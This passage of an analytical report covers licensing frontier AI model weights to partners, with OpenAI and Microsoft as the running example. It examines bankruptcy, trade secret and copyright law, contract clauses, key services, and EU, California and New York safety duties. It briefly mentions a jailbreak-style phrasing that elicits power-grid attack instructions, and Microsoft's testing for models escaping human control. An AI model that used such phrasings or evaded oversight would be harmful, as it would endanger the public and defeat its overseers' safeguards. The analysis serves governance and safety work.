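3. If it keeps them, it must pay all royalties due and may not deduct what the developer owes it under the contract.
4. If the partner asks in writing, the trustee must hand over the intellectual property it holds, but only "to the extent provided in such contract".

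The partner keeps its rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy, including any exclusivity. But it can't make the developer perform the rest of the contract, so the developer need not repair the model, help to fine-tune it or lend its engineers. As FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use* points out, the partner also gets no rights to anything the developer creates after filing for bankruptcy, so it would have only the older models.

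If the contract for encrypted weights requires the developer to deliver the key on request, the partner can argue that the trustee has to hand it over. If the contract only requires the developer to run a key service, the trustee can probably treat that as another duty the bankruptcy has ended and shut the service down. But the trustee is not allowed to stop the partner from getting the technology from someone else. Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) says that the partner also keeps its rights under an escrow agreement.

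Section 365(n) may not cover model weights. The Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets and copyrighted works, but only as far as other laws protect them. The law firm Baker Donelson thinks a licence to secret weights likely qualifies, whereas a contract for access to a service may not. On that view, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models would be safer than a right to send requests to Claude. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, found virtually no bankruptcy cases about AI assets that might settle these questions. The partner may also lose this protection if the weights stop being a trade secret, which could happen if a failing developer has dismissed the staff who kept them secret.

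In *Mission Product v. Tempnology* (2019), a trademark case, the Supreme Court held that a bankrupt company that rejects a licence breaches the contract but does not cancel rights already granted. A partner with a readable copy of the model could therefore probably keep using it, but a partner with only an encrypted copy could not use it without the key.

An older case also favours the party that already has the technology. After the software firm Inslaw filed for bankruptcy in 1985, the US Department of Justice kept using Inslaw's case-tracking program and installed it in 23 more offices. Inslaw argued that this violated the automatic stay, the rule that stops others from seizing a bankrupt company's property. An appeals court disagreed in 1991 and left Inslaw to bring an ordinary lawsuit over the contract or its trade secrets.

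How much a partner must pay to keep a licence depends on what it still owes. In *Prize Frize* (1994), a court ruled that fixed monthly licence fees counted as royalties whatever the contract called them, so the licensee had to keep paying. Microsoft might owe very little, because under the April 2026 terms it no longer shares its revenue from OpenAI's models.

If the partner goes bankrupt instead, American law generally doesn't let the developer end an unfinished contract just because of the filing. In 1987 an appeals court found that a customer had violated the automatic stay by ending a contract for that reason, and a developer that programmed its key service to cut off a bankrupt partner might face the same complaint. But the developer could often stop the partner from transferring a non-exclusive licence to a buyer, and Morgan Lewis lists four federal appeals circuits that might not let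 the partner keep such a licence without the developer's consent.

### When the host can read what it may not use

If the developer rents ordinary servers and the host copies the model from their memory to improve a rival, the developer can sue for breach of the hosting contract. It can also rely on trade secret law, which applies to people who never signed the contract, such as a competitor that knowingly buys the stolen file.

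Under the U.S. Code (2021), information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Weights easily meet the first condition while a model is new. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models on rented accelerators, notes that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible extra cost. If the developer wins a trade-secret suit against the host, a federal court can forbid further use and award damages. If the host acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add as much as twice that sum.

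Whether a developer has taken reasonable measures to keep its weights secret depends on the facts, but the law does not require perfect secrecy. A developer that shares its weights with a host under a strict confidentiality agreement may well have done enough. Dreyfus' European guide, *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), goes further, listing technical access controls alongside contracts and organisational rules. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving staff access to weights only when they need it, and lists encrypted processing as a newer defence. If most developers adopt such methods, a court may come to expect them.

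Hiding the weights can therefore have legal value even when the developer trusts its host. If a technician leaves the host for a rival and takes the weights along, the rival's lawyers will argue that the weights were not a secret because thousands of the host's employees could read them. The developer has a much better answer if the machines were protected and it can show a log of every key release.

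Licensing a partner a copy of the weights that it can read weakens the developer's trade secret claim unless the partner guards that copy too. If Microsoft kept OpenAI's weights on a poorly secured network, a thief could argue that OpenAI had failed to protect its secret because it hadn't required better security. Once someone has published the weights and they are widely known, the developer can still sue the person who leaked them, but it will struggle to stop strangers from using them because they are no longer secret.

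### Is there a copyright in weights?

Copyright would help most after a leak, because it lets an owner act against anyone who copies a work. But Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are largely not copyrightable. American copyright requires a human author, and an algorithm sets the value of each weight. Copyright also doesn't protect procedures, and Henderson and Lemley describe weights as effectively a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

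A developer could reply that its staff chose the data, designed the model and decided which answers to reward, so it should own copyright in the weights just as a photographer does in a picture recorded by a camera. The photographer's claim is stronger, though, because a photographer knows roughly what the picture will contain, while no engineer has a particular value in mind for any given weight. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), there is no settled precedent, but weights are less likely than source code to qualify for copyright. European law also protects some databases, but Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* doubts that weights have the systematic arrangement this protection requires.

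The lack of copyright could also weaken contracts. Henderson and Lemley report that some American courts won't enforce a term that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. They are mainly concerned with standard terms that developers attach to widely available models, and in 2024 they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce such terms. A negotiated contract about secret weights should be easier to enforce, because trade secret law supports it. Henderson and Lemley are more doubtful about terms that stop a customer from building a competing model, which include bans on distillation.

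A host that breaks into its own protected machines might not violate copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks only when they protect copyrighted works. The developer would have to argue that the lock protected its code as well as the model weights, since people wrote the code and copyright can cover it.

A different copyright problem could affect the partner, because models memorise parts of the books and articles they are trained on. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if the law treats a model as containing a copy of such a work, copying the model, for example by downloading it to a company's server, infringes the author's rights again. A partner that asks for its own copy of the weights should also ask the developer to cover any claims from authors.

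### A licence that ends in 2032

A hypothetical licence expires on 31 December 2032, the year Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models end. The partner has a readable copy of the developer's model. The partner has retrained all the weights to make a spreadsheet model, added a small low-rank correction to make a legal assistant, and distilled a model for phones. It has promised some customers that these products will work until the end of 2034.

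| What the partner has | If the contract says nothing | What the contract should say |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights, with backups and test copies | It must stop using them, but may not have to delete them | Delete every copy by a fixed date |
| The spreadsheet model | It can argue that the retrained numbers are its own | Treat any model whose training began from the weights as a copy |
| The correction for the legal assistant | It can probably keep it | Let it keep the correction, but not a version merged with the original |
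| The distilled phone model | It can probably keep it | Say whether it may keep models trained on the original's answers |
| Spreadsheet tasks and scoring programs | It keeps them | Confirm that it keeps them |
| Customers with contracts until 2034 | It must disappoint them or buy an extension | Ban longer promises, or set a period and price for winding down |

The contract has to define a derived model by how the partner made it. A definition based on matching weights would fail, because retraining can change every weight slightly while preserving most of what the original model learned.

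Letting the partner keep a merged model while deleting the original would also be a mistake. The merged weights are *V* = *W* + *BA*, where *W* is the original weights and *BA* is the partner's correction. If the partner has kept *B* and *A*, it can recover the original by calculating *W* = *V* − *BA*, apart from small rounding errors.

Deletion is the hardest part to prove, because a company that has been able to read a file could always have another copy somewhere, and no test can show that it doesn't. The developer can demand a list of all copies made since delivery, a signed statement from a senior executive and an inspection by an outside auditor. None of these is technical proof, but they give the developer grounds to sue if the statement turns out to be false. If the copy is encrypted, the developer can destroy the key instead, provided the key never left the protected machines.

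Suppose that in March 2034 the developer notices that the partner's spreadsheet product still makes some of the same odd mistakes as the old model. If the contract said nothing about derived models, the developer would have to persuade a court to order the partner to disclose its training records, then show that the product was built from the old model's weights and that the partner had no right to keep it. If the contract required a register of derived models, the partner would have to name the model its product came from, and an entry for the old model would nearly settle the dispute.

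Suppose the product earned $400 million in 2033 and the court considers 20% a fair royalty. The developer would receive $80 million, and up to $160 million more if the partner acted wilfully and maliciously. The trade secret claim might fail if better models were free to download by 2033, because the old weights would have little value as a secret. The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but would normally recover only its actual loss, so it might want the contract to set a reasonable sum for damages in advance.

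### Clauses and the controls that support them

Software running on the same machines as the model can enforce some limits on a partner, but others depend on the partner's honesty and the threat of a lawsuit.

| Clause | What it should settle | Technical control |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Which models and products it covers, and whether the partner may fine-tune, distil or resell | The key service can refuse to release the key to unapproved software; none for what the partner does with the answers |
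| Number of copies | How many, and who keeps the register | The key service can count the machines that receive the key; none for a readable copy |
| Place of copies | Which data centres and countries | The key service can accept only listed chips, though attestation doesn't by itself show where a chip is |
| Who holds the keys | Who can release, refuse and replace them | A key service in a protected area, or a key split among the parties |
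| Security standard | Required protections, staff checks and a deadline for reporting theft | Attestation can confirm the software version; none for guards, locks or staff |
| Logs and audit | What the developer may see and inspect | Signed key-release logs on the developer's own machines; for a readable copy, only the partner's logs |
| Release events | When the partner gets the key without the developer's consent | Escrow of a key share; none can establish that a disputed event has happened |
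| Derived models | Which models count, and who may keep them | Fine-tuning inside a protected area that encrypts the result; none for distilled models |
| Expiry | The last day of use, winding down and deletion | Approvals that lapse unless the key service renews them; none for a readable copy |

Microsoft has itself started to limit where others may run its models. *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Microsoft offered companies licences to the weights of its MAI models, which they may run only in Azure. *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado, 2026) adds that customers can adapt a model without Microsoft publishing the weights. Since Microsoft owns the data centres, it can check compliance more easily than a developer whose model runs on someone else's machines.

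The automatic controls need limits, because a key service that can stop a thief can also cut off a partner that has done nothing wrong. The contract could let the developer withdraw a key immediately only in listed emergencies, such as a suspected theft, and require it to restore access within, say, 48 hours unless an arbitrator agrees that the danger is real. A fixed payment for each day of wrongful refusal would spare the partner from proving its lost profits and make it expensive for the developer to use the key as a bargaining tool.

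## Who answers for safety when a partner runs or modifies a licensed copy?

A contract can settle who may run a model, but the people the model might harm are not parties to it. To protect them, a developer tests its model before release, limits what customers may do with it and watches for abuse. Much of this work covers only the developer's own service. A partner with the weights can run the model with different safeguards or train it into something the developer has never tested. The law mostly holds the original developer responsible unless the partner's changes are very large.

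### Safeguards that stay behind

A copy of a model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but a partner that runs the copy has to supply its own monitoring and filters for prompts and responses.

Suppose OpenAI discovers that an odd phrasing gets its model to explain how to attack a power grid. OpenAI can update the filter on its own service the same day, but a copy that Microsoft runs stays exposed until OpenAI warns Microsoft and Microsoft updates its own filter.

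Fine-tuning also makes the developer's test results less useful, because the developer ran the tests before the partner changed the model. If Microsoft trains a GPT model on thousands of spreadsheet tasks, someone has to check whether it still refuses the requests it refused before, and OpenAI can't do that if it has never received the modified model.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

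Microsoft and OpenAI tried to solve this with a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a policy statement for the British government, says that any model that reached an agreed level of capability needed a review before its first release or before anyone built it into a product. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft said the companies had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

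The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* calls the details of the board "opaque", which is fair. It is unclear whether the board could stop a release or only advise against one.

Microsoft reportedly acted without the board's clearance at least once, when it quietly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the April 2026 New Yorker investigation that reported this, in which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

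Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* also reports that Altman failed to share information about the test and that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. A denial from OpenAI is weak evidence about the test itself, because Microsoft ran it. Microsoft's 2023 statement that the board had reviewed GPT-4 doesn't contradict the report, since the review could have happened after the test in India and before the model's public launch in March 2023.

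If the report is right, the board worked only as long as both companies chose to respect it. Microsoft had the model, the machines and the users, so it could start the test without OpenAI. If the model had run only on protected machines and OpenAI had held the key, OpenAI could have withheld it until the board approved the test. A contract could require a safety review before the key is released, but a developer might then slow the review to delay a partner's competing product.

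It is unknown whether the board still exists. The companies did not mention it in their October 2025 or April 2026 announcements. In October, they promised safety guardrails for post-AGI models but did not define them, and these may include a similar review.

### Microsoft's rules for models it did not train

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how the company tests its most advanced models for five dangerous abilities: helping to make weapons of mass destruction, helping with destructive cyberattacks, doing expert work autonomously, escaping human control and manipulating people at scale.

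Microsoft first tests a model on general benchmarks of skills such as reasoning and programming. If the model performs at the frontier, specialists examine it more closely and rate its risks as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft promises to deploy a model only when safeguards have brought the ratings down to low or medium, and to pause development if it can't do so.

The framework covers some models from other companies. Microsoft runs the first round of tests when it fine-tunes another company's model using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A lighter adaptation, such as a GPT model trained for Excel, would probably use far less and go through only Microsoft's general AI governance programme.

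It is less clear who tests an OpenAI model that Microsoft sells unchanged. Microsoft says it tests "any model" that falls under the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York, which could include GPT models. But it describes its framework as covering its own most advanced models, so it probably leaves this testing to OpenAI. Its plans for loss of control and manipulation are narrower still. Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for these risks, and it describes the framework's role in both as governing "first party" development.

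*Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft began selling GPT-6 Astra through Foundry on 2 September 2026, although OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity. Under Microsoft's framework, a critical rating would require further review and safeguards before release. The two companies define their ratings separately, so OpenAI's "Critical" may not mean the same level of danger as Microsoft's. Microsoft may have done its own review or relied on OpenAI's.

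The framework also doesn't state whether its security promises cover a licensed copy of OpenAI's weights. Microsoft promises to encrypt the weights of high-risk models, restrict access to them and protect them against most cybercrime groups and insider threats.

### Who counts as the provider in Europe

The EU AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the provider as the company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the European market under its own name. The provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

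Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

When a partner uses a licensed copy without changing it, the original developer remains the provider, even if the developer delivers the model outside Europe and the partner builds it into a product that it sells in Europe. But if the developer has clearly excluded the European market, the partner becomes the provider. OpenAI could use such an exclusion only for a model that it didn't sell in Europe itself.

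A partner that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The partner then has to document only its own changes. But if the original had systemic risk, the partner must also notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models.

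California's threshold is a fixed number of operations instead of a share of the operations used to train the original model. Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The European threshold would then be 2 × 10²⁶. The table shows how each law would treat three modifications by a partner. It uses the more likely reading of California's law, which counts only the partner's own computing.

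| Operations the partner uses | Share of the original | Above the EU threshold? | Above California's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 5% | No | No |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 20% | No | Yes |
| 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 40% | Yes | Yes |

If the partner doesn't know how much computing the developer used and can't estimate it, the European threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk drops to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example, that is a sixtieth of the earlier threshold, and even the smallest of the three modifications is nine times as large as the new one. A partner therefore has a good reason to ask the developer for the figure. Microsoft could probably estimate it for any model that OpenAI trained on Azure, because it would know how many chips OpenAI used and for how long.

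The Commission has also not settled whether several small modifications add up. A partner that ran four rounds of training, each using 10% of the computing used to train the original model, would stay below a third every time but reach 40% in total. Given this uncertainty, the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total.

Holding a model's weights can affect who is responsible for it. The Commission writes in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. Anthropic might count as the modifier if Amazon customised Claude by sending training examples to a service Anthropic ran, but Microsoft is clearly the modifier if it retrains a licensed copy of a GPT model on its own.

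### Below the European threshold

Most fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model, and neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for the result. Orrick concludes that responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider, unless the partner puts the modified model on the market under its own name. Microsoft might fall under that exception if it sold a fine-tuned GPT model as a Microsoft model. It is less clear whether the exception applies when the model is only one part of Copilot, because Copilot is a product rather than a model.

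OpenAI could thus be responsible in Europe for a version of its model that it has never seen. The Act doesn't oblige a partner to tell the developer what it changed, so Orrick recommends that the developer use the licence to secure prompt reports of every modification, documents good enough for the regulator, a right to audit, and compensation for any fine the partner causes. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has announced such terms.

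The EU's duty to secure AI models probably extends to copies held by a partner. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that providers of models with systemic risk must protect "both the model and its physical infrastructure". Weights stolen from a partner are the same model, so it would be odd if the duty covered only the developer's own network. But the duty falls on the provider, and a partner that is only a licensee has no matching duty under these rules, so OpenAI would have to secure Microsoft's copy through its contract with Microsoft.

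The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act. Developers may also have some time to resolve the gaps. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

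### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

A partner that fine-tunes a licensed model most likely becomes a frontier developer under California law only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The law counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards that threshold, along with the original training run, but its definition of a developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used". The law could also be read to mean that a partner inherits the original developer's total, but then a single day of fine-tuning a GPT model would turn any company into a frontier developer, which can hardly be the intention.

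An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered much smaller modifications. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it applied to any model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model, which would include all three modifications in the table. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that SB 1047 would also have required developers to take steps against misuse of their models by others, whereas SB 53 does not make them liable for such misuse.

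SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Supplying a partner counts as deployment, so OpenAI would have to publish its report by the time it gave Microsoft a copy for use in products, even if the public launch were weeks away. OpenAI could wait if Microsoft received the copy mainly to help develop or evaluate the model.

Microsoft may also have to publish its own reports. California requires one whenever a frontier developer deploys a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", without specifying that the developer must have trained the original. If Microsoft is a frontier developer because of its own models, it would arguably have to publish a report on a heavily modified GPT model too.

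Microsoft's first reasoning model may be too small to give the company that status. Sweezy reports that the model, MAI-Thinking-1, uses about 35 billion weights for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 480 trillion tokens, far more than a model of that size would normally get. But Microsoft aligned its safety framework with California's law, which suggests that it expects the law to apply to it eventually.

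SB 53 offers little protection for model weights held by a partner. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. That could include a copy of an unfinished model in a partner's data centre. But the law doesn't define "unreleased", and a model that anyone can use through ChatGPT or Copilot has presumably been released, even though its weights are secret. If so, the requirement doesn't cover the copies that partners use in their products.

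The reporting rules don't fill the gap. A developer must report a theft of weights to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but only if the theft leads to death or injury. If someone stole a GPT model from Microsoft, OpenAI might not discover the theft until Microsoft told it. If nobody was killed or injured, neither company would have to report the theft under this rule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains that it covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. The act has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment adopted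 California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Because the amended law follows California's closely, a partner that fine-tunes a licensed copy will probably be in much the same position in both states.

### Is a second holder good for safety?

A second company with a working copy can keep a model running if the developer fails. Hospitals and public offices may come to depend on a model, and such a failure seemed possible in November 2023, when OpenAI was at risk of losing nearly all its staff in a week. The second copy matters less if customers have a good substitute. Suleyman has described a plan to build models three to six months behind OpenAI's, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't be left exposed in OpenAI catastrophy*, and many customers could accept a model that far behind during an emergency.

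A second holder also brings a second safety team, which may find dangers that the developer missed. Whether this makes the public safer depends on who can approve a release. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each company's team has an 80% chance of finding it, working independently and without sharing results. With a single company, the chance that the team misses the flaw and approves the model is 20%. If both companies must approve the model, that chance falls to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If either company can release it alone, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, because only one team has to miss the flaw.

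The Deployment Safety Board seemed to require both Microsoft and OpenAI to agree to a release. If the New Yorker's report is right, Microsoft released a model in India without OpenAI's agreement. Sharing test results would help, because a company that knows about a flaw is less likely to release the model, but it wouldn't have helped in India, where Microsoft reportedly went ahead against OpenAI's advice.

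Some people may worry more about the developer than about the partner. If a single company controls the most capable AI, its leaders can cut off customers, raise prices or use the model for their own ends. A partner with its own copy can keep serving customers the developer has cut off. But it can't stop the developer from misusing the model, and if the partner is Microsoft, two very powerful companies have the model instead of one.

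Despite these benefits, giving a partner a copy raises the risk of a leak and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. When a model causes harm, the developer can blame the partner's fine-tuning, while the partner can blame the developer's training. A developer that withdraws a dangerous model also can't switch off a partner's readable copy, which makes mistakes harder to correct. Users refused by one company can try the other, so the model's safety depends partly on the weaker of the two companies' safeguards.

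A developer can provide most of the benefits without giving a partner a copy that it may release independently. An escrow agent can hold a share of the key in case the developer fails, and the partner's safety team can test the model on protected machines. A truly independent second holder is needed only to limit the developer's power. That is a weak reason to let a second company release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and requiring both companies to approve each release would be much safer. If misuse of the model would do little harm, a second holder poses much less risk to the public, and continuity may well matter more than having one company to blame.
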